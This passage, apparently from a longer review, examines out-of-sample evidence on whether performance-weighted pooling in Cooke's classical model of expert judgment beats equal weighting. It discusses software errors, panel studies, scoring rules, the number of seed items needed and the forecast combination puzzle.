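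The errors in the program used by Flandoli and colleagues had the opposite effect. Their study compared the classical model with equal weighting, with individual experts and with a new model that scores experts by how close their central values are to the truth. Colson and Cooke say the results generally favoured the classical model in statistical accuracy. But Cooke reviewed the program and found that it optimised the weights incorrectly and confused the flat background range with the logarithmic one.

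Two of the datasets were small enough to rerun on a program that Cooke trusted. In one, with seven training items and eight test items, performance weighting's combined score fell from 0.093 to 0.072 but stayed above equal weighting's 0.046. In the other, on volcanic hazards at Vesuvius, Flandoli and colleagues had found performance weighting narrowly ahead, 0.377 to 0.365, but the rerun put equal weighting clearly ahead, 0.380 to 0.231. Cooke published this correction, although it counted against his own method.

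The results for the 62 panels relied on a program that Eggstaff wrote. After the 2014 paper appeared, Cooke and Eggstaff found some errors in the program by checking it against EXCALIBUR, the standard software for the classical model. Once the errors were corrected, the two programs agreed exactly. Colson and Cooke call the errors minor, but when they wrote, nobody had recalculated the results for the 62 panels.

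Every large analysis since then has used the same program. Its agreement with EXCALIBUR is good evidence that it computes the classical model's scores correctly. But the three largest sets of results cannot be used to check one another's calculations, because a mistake in how the program forms or averages the splits could affect all three.

### Sixty-two panels and every possible split

Eggstaff and colleagues analysed 62 panels, including much of the original Delft database. Cooke used each panel's average scores to compute the ratio of the performance-weighted score to the equal-weighted score. Performance weighting scored higher in 45 of the 62 panels. Cooke gives the geometric mean of the ratios as 2.46, while Colson and Cooke give 2.25. By either figure, the performance-weighted pool typically scored more than twice as high as the equal-weighted pool.

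The count of 62 overstates the number of separate panels, because Eggstaff and colleagues had divided every panel with more than 22 seed items. Colson and Cooke removed the resulting parts and the panels that also appear in their own collection. Performance weighting outperformed equal weighting on 31 of the 40 remaining panels and 14 of the 22 removed entries. The removed entries were slightly less favourable to performance weighting than the rest, so including them did not create the result.

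Eggstaff and colleagues also found that performance weighting won most often when the training set was small. It won in at least as many panels as equal weighting did at every difference in size between the training and test sets, but its lead shrank as the training set outgrew the test set. Its wins peaked when the test set had five more items than the training set. The researchers suggested that the method might stop improving beyond some number of seed items.

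In *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment*, Cooke, Wittmann and colleagues (2014) used only one or two seed items at a time to weight a panel of experts who had assessed whether two invasive species of carp would establish themselves in Lake Erie. They set weights on each item alone and each pair, then scored each weighted pool on all 15 items. The scores varied widely, but these pools tended to outperform the equally weighted pool. The test was not strictly out of sample, since the 15 items included the one or two used for training.

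The panel was also exceptionally good. Only two of its eleven experts had a statistical accuracy below 0.05, so almost any choice of expert would have been reasonable. Cooke and colleagues warn that the result comes from averaging over many tiny training sets and does not justify using only one or two seed items in a future panel.

### Thirty-three newer panels

Colson and Cooke applied the corrected program to their 33 panels, which had better funding and documentation than the early ones. The method's proponents had organised most of the 33. The Center for Disease Dynamics, Economics & Policy, where Colson worked, ran eleven, Aspinall ran another eleven, and the Delft group ran four.

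With 80% of the seed items in training, performance weighting was ahead in 26 panels and the geometric mean of the ratios was 1.44. The same weights had given a mean of 3.36 in-sample. One panel, on errors by flight crews, had a ratio of 7.5, more than twice as high as any other. Without it the mean would be 1.37. The median panel had a ratio of 1.40. (Three entries in Colson and Cooke's table of ratios appear to be misprints, but the averages agree with what the entries should have been.)

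The performance-weighted pool's lead came from its informativeness, which was about double the equal pool's, while its statistical accuracy was only about 75% of the equal pool's. Multiplying the two ratios gives roughly 1.5, close to the observed mean. Colson and Cooke regard the loss of statistical accuracy as small, because a difference between 0.5 and 0.6 is slight compared with the usual differences between experts, whereas doubling informativeness is substantial.

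The two parts behave so differently on new items because statistical accuracy depends entirely on the true values, while informativeness hardly depends on them. An expert who gives narrow ranges on eight questions will probably give narrow ranges on the next two, but some of an expert's high accuracy score on the training items is luck. Cooke expected in 2013 that experts chosen for their accuracy would at worst do no better on new items than experts chosen at random.

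A pool of one or two average experts is less accurate than an average of the whole panel. Cooke and colleagues report that about three-quarters of the experts in their 49 panels had a statistical accuracy below 0.05. An equal pool of such experts can still be accurate, because averaging distributions that disagree produces wide ranges. A pool that drops most of the experts loses this protection, so its accuracy depends on how well the remaining experts were chosen.

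### How much is lost when equal weighting wins?

Equal weighting did better than performance weighting in seven of the 33 panels. The ratios were 0.44 for a panel on surgical procedures, 0.68 for chronic wasting disease in deer, 0.79 for underground gas pipes, 0.84 for volcanic hazards near Naples, 0.88 for ice sheets, 0.89 for volcanic eruptions in Iceland and 0.997, effectively a tie, for errors by air traffic controllers.

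Performance weighting typically scored 1.7 times as high as equal weighting on the panels where it won, while equal weighting typically scored only 1.3 times as high on the panels where it won. But each ratio averages over all the splits of a panel, and in practice a panel gets only one set of weights. The halves that Cooke compared in 2008 include one loss by a factor of 350 and another by a factor of 40, so an unlucky set of weights can do far worse than these averages.

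Colson and Cooke examine one success and one failure in detail. The success, Biol_Agent, had twelve experts and twelve seed items and concerned the doses at which bioterror agents harm people. In-sample, performance weighting scored about four times as high as equal weighting. Out of sample, the ratio was 1.3 with 10% of the items in the training set, 2.0 with 80% and 2.4 with 90%. The experts' scores also became steadier as the training set grew. Both trends are what we should see if more seed items identify the better experts more reliably.

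The failure was the San Diego panel on surgical procedures, which had eight experts and ten seed items. Out of sample, performance weighting lost to equal weighting at every size of training set, with ratios between 0.27 and 0.58. More training data did not help, since the ratio was lower at 80% than at 50%. An analyst could not have seen the problem from the in-sample scores alone, because performance weighting led on those here too, by 0.61 to 0.36.

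Colson and Cooke offer two tentative explanations. The first is that the performance-weighted pool coincided with the best expert in Biol_Agent, whereas the best expert in San Diego scored far below the pool. Their table contradicts the claim about Biol_Agent, since it gives the best expert a combined score of 0.31 and the pool 0.41. The second explanation is that San Diego's equal-weighted pool was unusually informative, with a score of 1.07 against 0.69 for the performance-weighted pool.

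The rest of the table supports the second explanation. In five of the 33 panels, the performance-weighted pool was either less informative in-sample than the equal-weighted pool or more informative by less than 10%. The out-of-sample ratios for these five were 0.44, 0.79, 0.84, 0.997 and 1.02. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 25 of the other 28 panels. So performance weighting shows little sign of an advantage on new items when it does not produce clearly narrower ranges. This pattern was found after the fact in a small group of panels, but an analyst can check informativeness on the seed items before choosing a scheme, because it is known as soon as the experts have answered.

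### Does the advantage grow with more training items?

The average ratio across the 33 panels rises with the size of the training set, from 1.22 with 10% of the items in training to 1.28 with 50%, 1.44 with 80% and 1.53 with 90%. Performance weighting won in 19 to 22 panels at sizes up to 50%, and in 24 to 26 at larger sizes. On the older panels, by contrast, Eggstaff and colleagues had found fewer wins with more training items. One possible reason is that the older equal-weight pools were often so inaccurate that a test with many items revealed it. Colson and Cooke also note that the older collection contained more panels with many seed items.

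Colson and Cooke interpret the rise as a real improvement in the weights. They argue that the general rise in statistical accuracy on shorter tests does not affect the ratio. For the equal pool, statistical accuracy and informativeness are almost uncorrelated across splits, so its average combined score is very nearly the product of its average accuracy and average informativeness. The ratio can therefore be written in terms of each score relative to equal weighting, and they conclude that the effect of a shorter test cancels out.

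The cancellation is incomplete, because a badly overconfident pool with narrow ranges can lose a long test and still win a two-item one. Nebraska, the one panel in which global performance weights lost in-sample, appears to be an example. Its out-of-sample ratio was 0.69 with half the items in training, 0.98 with 60%, 1.39 with 70% and 1.73 with 80%, so Colson and Cooke count it among the 26 wins. Yet the pool built from all ten items does badly on those same items, where it should have an advantage. The results most likely reverse because two items are too few to reveal the pool's overconfidence.

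Reclassifying Nebraska would barely change the overall result, since the probability of 25 wins in 33 by chance is still only about 0.002. The choice of split matters more. Performance weighting won a majority of panels at every training size, but at 20%, 30% and 40% the majority could easily have arisen by chance, with probabilities between 0.15 and 0.24. Averaged over all sizes, as in the earlier analysis, it won 23 panels, with a probability of 0.018. The 80% split that Colson and Cooke recommended is therefore among the most favourable to performance weighting. They had good reasons for choosing it, but they did so after seeing these results.

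Some of the panels are related, which weakens the evidence further. Eight of the 33 panels assessed grants made by one client, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation. Six of these concerned child health insurance, one tobacco and one childhood obesity. Colson's centre ran all eight, and performance weighting won in each. Counting them as a single win leaves 19 wins in 26, and the probability of at least that many by chance is 0.014. This is still evidence for performance weighting, but it is no longer overwhelming.

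Averaged over all training sizes, performance weighting won about as often in the 33 newer panels (70%) as in the 62 older entries (73%), but by much less. The mean ratio is 1.32 for the newer panels and at least 2.25 for the older entries. Combining the 33 newer panels with the 40 older ones that do not overlap gives 54 wins in 73, and Colson and Cooke put the probability of that result at 0.000025.

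### Forty-nine panels

The largest analysis, *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019), adds 16 panels to the same 33, for a total of 49. The additions include a second panel on ice sheets, two on Vesuvius, one on food prices after Brexit, one on political violence, and four on antibiotic resistance in France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. The version published in 2020 uses the same 49 panels.

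Performance weighting was ahead in 42 of the 49 panels, a result with a probability of about two in ten million if the schemes are equally good. The geometric mean of the ratios was 1.63. Only the 16 added panels provide new evidence, since the other 33 had already supplied 26 wins and a mean of 1.44.

If the results for the first 33 panels did not change, performance weighting won in all 16 of the new panels, with a mean ratio of about 2.1, and the seven panels in which equal weighting won are the same seven as before. Chance alone would produce 16 wins in 16 about once in 65,000 times. Counting the eight foundation panels as one and the four antibiotic panels as one still leaves 32 wins in 39, which has a probability of about 0.00004 by chance. Dependence of this kind between panels therefore cannot explain the result, but this calculation does not address faults that all the panels share,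 such as the short tests.

The statistical accuracy of the performance-weighted pools averaged 0.43, against 0.54 for the equal pools. Cooke and colleagues call this a modest penalty and conclude that the classical model makes pools much more informative without sacrificing statistical accuracy. They compare both figures with 0.5, the average score of a perfectly accurate assessor on a long test. But most of these tests had only two items, for which a perfectly accurate pool averages 0.56. The equal pools' average was close to that benchmark, while the performance-weighted pools' average was 0.13 below it.

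A rough calculation converts these averages into how often a pool's 90% ranges would contain the true value. If the pool's only fault is that its ranges are too narrow, equally at both ends, and every test has two items, the equal-weighted average of 0.54 corresponds to about 88% and the performance-weighted average of 0.43 to about 74%. Tests with more items, or pools with other faults, would give different figures. With five items, for instance, 0.43 would correspond to a little over 80%. Either way, the performance-weighted ranges miss more often than they should, while the equal-weighted ranges miss about as often as they should.

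Performance weighting does, however, make the pool more informative. Doubling a pool's informativeness roughly halves its 90% range, so performance weights give ranges about half as wide, but these contain the truth perhaps three-quarters of the time or somewhat more, instead of the intended 90%. This trade improves the combined score, but it might not suit someone designing a sea wall, for whom the values outside the range are the expensive ones.

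In-sample results only moderately predict which panels will do well out of sample. The rank correlation between a panel's in-sample ratio and its out-of-sample index is 0.5. Cooke and colleagues found that the quality of the best expert mattered most, and that the numbers of experts and seed items explained little of the variation.

### Work since 2020

Cooke extended the collection to 58 panels in 2022, with 615 experts and 693 seed items. The update compares the two schemes in-sample on all 58 panels but relies on the earlier result from 49 panels for out-of-sample performance, so the count of 42 wins does not include the nine added panels.

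de Nooy (2025), in *Cooke's Classical Model*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft, examined 49 panels by removing experts or seed items and recording how much each pool's statistical accuracy changed. Pools became more stable as the number of experts grew. Item-specific weights and optimised global weights gave more stable scores than equal weights did. This is surprising in view of how sharply individual experts' weights can change when a single item disappears. But a pool can keep the same score while its weights change, if one accurate expert replaces another. Stability under removal is in any case a different property from success in predicting the removed items, so the thesis does not count as a further cross-validation.

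Hartley and French used the Delft database to cross-validate a different rival to the classical model, a Bayesian model. French has some connection to the classical model, since Cooke credits him with suggesting the search for the best cutoff. The Bayesian model groups experts whose judgments are correlated, so that several experts who share one view do not count as several independent sources. It also uses the seed items to correct the experts' judgments, whereas the classical model uses them only to set weights. Compared with the classical model, it gave similar medians for the target questions, wider ranges, and higher statistical accuracy in cross-validation. That fits the results from the 33 and 49 panels, in which the classical model's ranges were too narrow on new items.

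## Does the winner depend on how the combined forecast is scored?

Nearly every win counted so far was on the combined score, which also sets the experts' weights. In the recent panels, performance weighting's narrower ranges more than made up for its lower statistical accuracy on new items. A score that rewarded narrow ranges differently might reverse some of those results.

Cooke wrote in 2008 that weights derived from a score need not do best on that score. He pointed to an analysis in which weighting experts by likelihood gave a pool with no better likelihood than other pools. Later work on the 49 panels suggests that a pool does score better when it is evaluated with the same score that set its weights. In *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025) measured statistical accuracy with five tests, using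 one to set the weights and another to score the pool. Unlike the classical model's standard test, the other four also use the position of each true value within its bin.

On the standard test, optimised weights set by that test averaged 0.55, compared with 0.32 for equal weighting. Optimised weights set by the other four tests also beat equal weighting on the standard test, averaging between 0.38 and 0.43. Weights from the standard test beat equal weighting on three of the four alternatives, scoring 0.49 against 0.38 or 0.39. Equal weighting won on the fourth by 0.69 to 0.50, but that test gives its highest scores when every true value lies near the median, so it favours ranges that are too wide. Rongen and colleagues advise against using it. All these comparisons are in-sample, and none of the five tests measures how narrow the ranges are.

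### Proper scoring rules and the rain example

Most forecasting research outside the classical model applies a strictly proper scoring rule to each forecast separately, so that only honest answers give the best expected score on every question, not just over a long series. For a forecast of rain with probability p, the quadratic score is

1 − 2(p − y)²

where y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is q expects a squared error of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. The Brier score is the same rule written as a penalty, 2(p − y)², so lower is better. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened.

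Cooke argues that such rules are unsuitable for weighting experts, using an example in which two experts each forecast the next day's weather on 1,000 days. Both give a 5% chance of rain on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. For expert 1, it rains on 5 of the days given 5%, on 15 of the days given 15%, and so on. For expert 2, it never rains on the 500 days given less than 50%, and it always rains on the other 500. Expert 1's average squared error is 0.1675, which gives a quadratic score of 0.665. Expert 2's is 0.0825, which gives a better score of 0.835.

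Cooke considers the two equally informative, because they give each probability equally often. Expert 1 is statistically perfectly accurate and expert 2 is "wildly inaccurate", yet expert 2 gets the better score. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) repeats the example with slightly less extreme weather, where it rains on 1 or 99 of each 100 days for expert 2. Expert 2 still wins on both the Brier score (0.18 against 0.34) and the logarithmic score (−0.32 against −0.50). The two experts would tie on the Brier score if it rained on 17 or 83 of each 100 days for expert 2. Nane and Cooke conclude that equal scores can hide large differences in quality and that analysts would struggle to explain the numbers to experts and decision makers.

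One objection is that expert 2 separates wet days from dry ones, while expert 1 does so only partly. Cooke calls them "equally informative" based on how often they give each probability, regardless of which days get it. Suppose protecting a crop costs a farmer some fraction of the loss from rain, and the farmer protects it whenever the stated chance of rain exceeds that fraction. If the fraction is one half, a farmer who follows expert 1 leaves the crop exposed on 125 wet days and protects it needlessly on 125 dry ones, while a farmer who follows expert 2 makes no mistakes. If the fraction is 0.1, both farmers protect the crop on 900 days, but the one who follows expert 1 loses five crops and the other loses none. Expert 2's farmer does at least as well at every fraction. Averaged over all fractions from 0 to 1, the farmer's expense is half the squared error plus a constant, so the quadratic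 score ranks the experts by their value to such farmers.

Cooke's objection is stronger when someone needs the probabilities themselves. An insurer who covered the 100 days to which expert 2 gave a 45% chance of rain would charge for 45 wet days and pay for none. The insurer could spot and correct this pattern with 1,000 past forecasts, but ten seed items from an expert panel would be too few. The example is also unusual because expert 2 is underconfident. Nane and Cooke say that underconfidence is relatively rare among experts, unlike overconfidence, which the quadratic score does penalise. The rain example therefore shows that the two kinds of score can disagree, but it is weak evidence about which pool would get the better quadratic score in a real panel.

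### Do the weights reward honest answers?

Clemen asked whether the classical model gives experts a positive incentive to report their beliefs honestly on each variable, and it does not. Cooke's theorem concerns an expert's average probabilities over a set of items, and it treats the possible outcomes as fixed. In a panel, the experts choose the boundaries of the bins, so they can score well without reporting their beliefs honestly.

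Suppose an expert believes that a percentage is about 50, with a standard deviation of 10. The expert's honest 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are roughly 34, 50 and 66, which have an informativeness of 0.74 over the range 0 to 100. If the expert states 20, 80 and 81 instead, the true value will almost certainly fall between the stated 5th percentile and the stated median. Informativeness rises to 1.45, because 45% of the stated probability now lies between 80 and 81. Stating 19, 20 and 80 has the same effect, except that the true value will almost certainly fall between the stated median and the stated 95th percentile. An expert who used each trick on four of ten such items, and gave ranges sure to miss on opposite sides for the other two, would get counts of (1, 4, 4, 1) and the maximum statistical accuracy of 0.83. An honest expert with perfect calibration averages 0.44.

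Any analyst who read such answers would find them absurd, so gaming is unlikely. But the example shows that the score can't guarantee honesty on single items, whereas a strictly proper rule applied to each item would penalize these answers.

In 2012 Lin and Huang tested the classical model with the Brier score, leaving out one seed item at a time. Colson and Cooke object that adding up scores item by item ignores the pattern of outcomes across items. If an expert gives heads a probability of one half on each of 100 tosses, the total score is the same after 100 heads as after 50 heads and 50 tails, although 100 heads would be overwhelming evidence against the expert.

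The objection holds for a single expert's score, but weights depend on how experts' scores compare. A rival who gives heads a probability of 0.9 has an average Brier penalty of 0.02 after 100 heads and 0.82 after an even split. The first expert's penalty is 0.5 in both cases, so the data determine which of the two gets more weight. The classical model's p-value is designed to show whether the better of the two is any good, which the total score can't show.

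### The recent panels on other scores

A rough calculation indicates how the logarithmic score would trade accuracy against narrow ranges. In Colson and Cooke's 33 panels, informativeness averaged about 0.5 for equal weighting and about twice that for performance weighting. If the pools' only fault is the width of their ranges, their 90% ranges cover about 42% of the background range under equal weighting and about 24% under performance weighting. The averages from the 49 panels suggest that these ranges contain the true value about 88% and 74% of the time, respectively.

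With those figures, the average logarithmic score, relative to a flat distribution, is 0.45 for equal weighting and 0.46 for performance weighting. The two methods are practically tied on this score, whereas the combined score would put performance weighting about 60% ahead. But if the performance-weighted ranges contain 80% of the true values, their logarithmic score is 0.66 and performance weighting wins clearly. The result on the logarithmic score therefore depends on the coverage rate, which two-item tests measure poorly.

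The continuous ranked probability score extends the quadratic score to quantities. If F(x) is the forecast probability that the quantity is x or less, and y is the true value, the score is

∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx

where 1(x ≥ y) is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, and for a forecast that puts all its probability on one number the score is simply the distance from that number to the truth. The classical model's statistical accuracy takes no account of distance, so a true value just above the 95th percentile counts the same as one ten times as large.

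This score also lets narrow forecasts compensate for poor calibration. Nane and Cooke consider a quantity that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Forecasting exactly that distribution gives an expected score of 0.167, the best possible. Spreading the probability evenly between 0 and 0.5 gives 0.25, and so does claiming certainty that the value is 0.5. Nane and Cooke object to this tie because the certain forecast is far worse calibrated than the spread-out one, although 0.5 is a reasonable guess if the aim is to be close to the true value.

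The score also has a practical drawback for panels, because it is in the same units as the question. Restating a length in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the score by 100. To average scores across questions about fish catches and infection rates, an analyst must first choose how to rescale them, and that choice can affect which pool wins.

### Which pool gives the better single estimate?

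Many users want one number from a combined forecast, such as the median. Eggstaff and colleagues compared the two pools' medians in their out-of-sample tests, and Colson and Cooke report that performance weighting's median was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions. Those predictions come from only 62 panels or parts of panels, and the largest ones dominate. A panel with 22 seed items, the most in that study, has about 4,100 times as many splits as a panel with ten, and it supplies 46 million predictions if each test item in each split counts as one. The 74% figure favours performance weighting, but it doesn't mean that 74% of panels would get a better median. An earlier experiment at Delft, which Cooke mentions in his reply to Clemen, found no significant difference between the two pools' medians.

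Cooke and colleagues report larger gains from the 49 panels. The plain average of the experts' medians typically had 1.65 times the error of the performance-weighted pool's median, with item-specific weights, and 1.46 times the error of the equal linear pool's median. The pools therefore reduced error by 39% and 32% (1 − 1/1.65 and 1 − 1/1.46), not by 65% and 46% as Cooke and colleagues state.

Most of this gain comes from pooling whole distributions before taking the median, which requires neither performance weights nor seed items. Pooling helps because the median of a pool is much less sensitive to a few very high answers than an average of medians is. In one panel on food-borne illness, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the medians of both linear pools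 were close to 200. The weights themselves account for the remaining factor of 1.13 (1.65 divided by 1.46), which makes the error about 12% smaller.

That 12% also appears to be in-sample. Cooke and colleagues describe no split into training and test sets for this comparison, so the weights seem to come from the same items used to measure the error. This affects the 65% figure but not the 46%, because equal weighting fits nothing to the data. The comparison uses 570 of the panels' 580 seed items. Leaving out the other ten works against performance weighting, because its median was exactly right on them, which would have made the ratio infinite.

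Nane and Cooke also measured percentage errors on the same panels, again in-sample for the optimised pools, and the results were less consistent. In the median panel, the average error was 84% of the true value for equal weighting, 74% for global performance weights and 60% for item-specific weights. The geometric mean across panels was 95% for both equal and global weights, and 84% for item-specific weights. Global weights, which the large cross-validation studies used, therefore beat equal weighting on the median but tied with it on the geometric mean.

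Giving good medians is also partly a separate skill from giving good ranges. Nane and Cooke identified the expert in each panel with the smallest percentage error. Half of these experts had a statistical accuracy of 0.02 or less.

### Two kinds of equal weighting

"Equal weighting" can mean averaging the experts' probabilities (the linear pool) or averaging their percentiles (quantile averaging). Cooke and colleagues illustrate the difference with two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Quantile averaging gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely to contain the truth. The linear pool gives a range of about 0 to about 11, with nearly all the probability near the two ends. With the usual background range, it puts less than 0.5% probability on the interval from 5 to 6.

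Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler suggested in 2013 that averaging percentiles might be the better method. There is a good argument for this when the experts are well calibrated. Suppose two experts make independent, normally distributed errors of the same size and each gives correct 90% ranges. Averaging their percentiles produces a range of the same width, centred on the average of their estimates, which tends to be closer to the truth. This range contains the true value 98% of the time, so it is already too wide for a 90% range. The linear pool's range is wider still, because disagreement between the experts adds to its spread.

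However, real experts are mostly overconfident. Quantile averaging preserves their overconfidence, while the linear pool's extra width offsets some of it. Colson and Cooke report that quantile averaging had a statistical accuracy below 0.05 in 18 of the 33 panels and below 0.001 in nine. In their results table, the equal-weight linear pool was below 0.05 in only one. Neither method fits weights to the seed items, so the comparison avoids the in-sample problem. For panels like these, the evidence favours the linear pool whenever the ranges matter.

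### The Great Barrier Reef study

Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, compared both kinds of equal weighting with performance weighting on several measures. Fifty-eight experts, randomly assigned to eight groups, answered 13 questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey of a particular reef would find. They answered by email, discussed one another's estimates, and then revised their own in private. For each question they gave a lowest, highest and best estimate, and their confidence that the range would contain the truth. The researchers converted these answers into 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

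The table shows the median result across the eight groups. The last column is the width of the 90% range as a share of the span of the experts' answers.

| Pool | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Combined score | True values inside the 90% range | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal linear pool | 0.36 | 1.14 | 0.41 | 85% | 0.42 |
| Quantile averaging | 0.10 | 1.51 | 0.14 | 77% | 0.25 |
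| Optimised performance weights | 0.36 | 1.56 to 1.68 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 85% | 0.33 or more |

Quantile averaging has the narrowest ranges, but it comes last on the combined score and on the share of true values inside the range. Performance weighting has the best combined score but ties with the equal linear pool on statistical accuracy, so its advantage over that pool again comes from narrower ranges. In the median group, every method gives better best estimates than the median individual expert, but optimised performance weights do worse than that expert in some groups.

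The comparison is in-sample, as Hemming and colleagues state, and this favours the performance-weighted pools. The eight groups all answered the same 13 questions, so they are not independent tests, and one unexpected outcome on the reef could worsen every group's score.

Statistical accuracy also depends on the medians, so it can rank experts differently from the coverage of their ranges. In an example by Hemming and colleagues, one expert's 90% ranges contain nine of ten true values, but the medians are always too high, and the expert scores 0.003 for statistical accuracy. Another expert's ranges contain only eight of the values, but that expert scores 0.83. A decision maker who mainly wants the true values to fall inside the ranges might prefer the first expert. Hemming and colleagues recommend agreeing on the measures before the panel begins.

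The handling of zeros also affected the scores. On two of the 13 questions the true value was zero, but the software could not accept a lower estimate of exactly zero, so the researchers replaced such estimates with 0.00001. The true value then fell just below the range of every expert who had correctly allowed for zero. When the researchers raised the two true values to 0.000011, the median statistical accuracy of each linear pool, whether equally or performance-weighted, rose above 0.53.

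## How many seed items does it take to justify unequal weights?

Ten seed items are usually enough to identify a very poor expert but not to rank several good ones. One or two true values outside an expert's ranges can decide that expert's weight. The table shows this for an expert whose ranges miss an increasing number of true values, all of which fall below the stated 5th percentile.

| True values below the 5th percentile | True values per bin | Statistical accuracy |
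|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 4, 0 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 3, 0 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 4, 3, 3, 0 | 0.008 |

A third surprise divides an expert's weight by five, and a fourth divides it again by about seven. Two equally informative experts with two and three surprises would get 83% and 17% of the weight. Moving one surprise from one expert to the other would swap these shares, and luck can easily produce a difference of one surprise. If an expert's 5th percentiles are so high that 20% of true values fall below them, the chance of exactly two surprises of this kind in ten items is 30%, and the chance of exactly three is 20%.

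Cooke's simulations also show how noisy the scores are. On ten items, an expert whose 90% ranges contain 80% of the true values has an average statistical accuracy of 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.25. An expert whose ranges contain 60% still scores above 0.05, the usual rejection level, almost half the time. By Cooke's rules of thumb, ten items are enough to distinguish good experts from one who is severely overconfident and biased in one direction. If the overconfident expert is unbiased, about 20 items are needed. Even 50 items are not enough to distinguish a perfectly accurate expert from a mildly overconfident one.

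Real panels are just as sensitive to individual seed items. Cooke removed the 23 seed items of the atmospheric dispersion panel one at a time. Ten of the removals changed which experts received any weight, and two moved the second-ranked expert ahead of the first.

In the 2018 ice-sheet panel, any of seven experts could have received all the weight, depending on which three items were left out of the training set. Yet 12 of the 20 experts received no weight in any training set. The items consistently separated a leading group of eight from the rest, but they did not settle the order within that group.

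### When one expert gets all the weight

These swings matter more because the weight often goes to a single expert. In Colson and Cooke's 33 panels, optimised global weighting gave one expert all the weight in 14 panels, and item-specific weighting did so in 12.

Panels that gave all the weight to their best expert did better on new items than the others, even though no other expert could cancel out that person's errors. Cooke and colleagues report that the out-of-sample validity index averaged 2.0 in these panels and 1.4 in the rest. Since the average over all 49 panels was 1.63, roughly 20 must have given one expert all the weight.

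Colson and Cooke's results for individual panels show where the difference comes from.

| | One expert has all the weight | Experts share the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Number of panels | 14 | 19 |
| Panels in which performance weighting was ahead out of sample | 13 | 13 |
| Mean out-of-sample validity index | 1.87 | 1.19 |
| Informativeness relative to the equal pool, in-sample | 2.7 times | 1.6 times |

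Single-expert pools have much narrower ranges than the equal pool, which accounts for their higher index. Dividing the index by the ratio of informativeness gives a rough estimate of statistical accuracy on new items, relative to the equal pool. This estimate is about 0.7 for the single-expert pools and 0.76 for the shared ones, so there is no sign that concentrating the weight made the pools more accurate. The 13 wins in the first column include Nebraska, whose winning index is probably due more to its two-item tests than to the expert.

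The panels also differ in the quality of their experts. The cutoff search is more likely to give one expert all the weight when the panel has an outstanding member. Cooke and colleagues found an average index of 2.1 where the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, and 1.2 where it was below. Giving one expert all the weight is therefore unlikely to produce an index of 2.0 in a panel without such an expert.

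Whether unstable weights do harm depends on how many experts on the panel score well. Cooke expects the fluctuations to cancel out when a panel has several high scorers, since it matters little which of them gets the most weight. If it has one or none, a poor expert can get the weight by luck. Cooke gives the example of a panel on fistulas in which all eight experts scored poorly. When weights were set on one or two items, performance weighting beat equal weighting in only 21 of 55 trials for the fistula panel, compared with 116 of 120 for the Asian carp panel.

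### When estimated weights do worse than equal weights

The basic trade-off is easiest to see with two forecasters who each give a single number. Suppose their errors are independent and average zero, with variances σ₁² and σ₂². If the first forecaster has weight w and the second has 1 − w, the expected squared error of the weighted average is

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂²

This is smallest at

w* = σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

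and any other weight adds an excess of

(w − w*)²(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Equal weighting misses the best weight by a fixed amount, ½ − w*. A weight ŵ estimated from past errors misses it by an amount that depends on which questions the forecasters happened to answer. Since the sum of the variances multiplies both excesses, estimated weights win on average only if

E[(ŵ − w*)²] < (½ − w*)²

The analyst might, for example, make each weight inversely proportional to the forecaster's mean squared error on n past questions. If the errors are normally distributed, the left side is roughly 4w*²(1 − w*)²/n. With error variances of 1 and 1.5, w* is 0.6, so the left side is about 0.23/n and the right side is 0.01. The analyst therefore needs about 23 past questions to do as well as equal weighting.

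| Error variances | Best weight w* | Squared error, best weight | Squared error, equal weights | Squared error, weights from 10 questions | Questions needed to beat equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 23 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 7 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.86 | 2 |

The number of questions needed depends almost entirely on how much the forecasters differ in accuracy. When one forecaster's typical error is twice the other's (variances of 1 and 4), even a handful of questions gives useful weights, and weights based on ten questions reduce squared error by 31% compared with equal weighting. When the typical errors differ by only 22% (variances of 1 and 1.5), weights based on ten questions make the average about 5% worse than equal weighting, and even perfect weights would improve it by only 4%.

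Unnecessary weights add more error in larger panels. If two forecasters are equally good, weighting them by their errors on ten questions raises the expected squared error by 9%. For a very large panel of equally good forecasters, the increase is 33%, because those who happened to do well on the ten questions get far too much weight.

Forecasters also tend to share some errors, which no choice of weights can remove. Adding a shared error with a variance of 1 to the first case in the table reduces the best possible improvement from 4% to 1.5%.

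The classical model pools whole distributions, so these figures do not apply to it directly. Its weights are also more volatile. In this example, with variances of 1 and 1.5 and ten questions, the estimated weight typically differs from 0.6 by about 0.15, whereas a single surprise can move a classical-model weight from 0.83 to 0.17.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Economic forecasters have often found that a simple average beats a combination using weights estimated from past performance. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), Smith and Wallis showed in 2009 that the estimated weights are often further from the true optimum than equal weights are, which reverses the inequality above. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) notes that their result requires the best weights to be close to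 equal.

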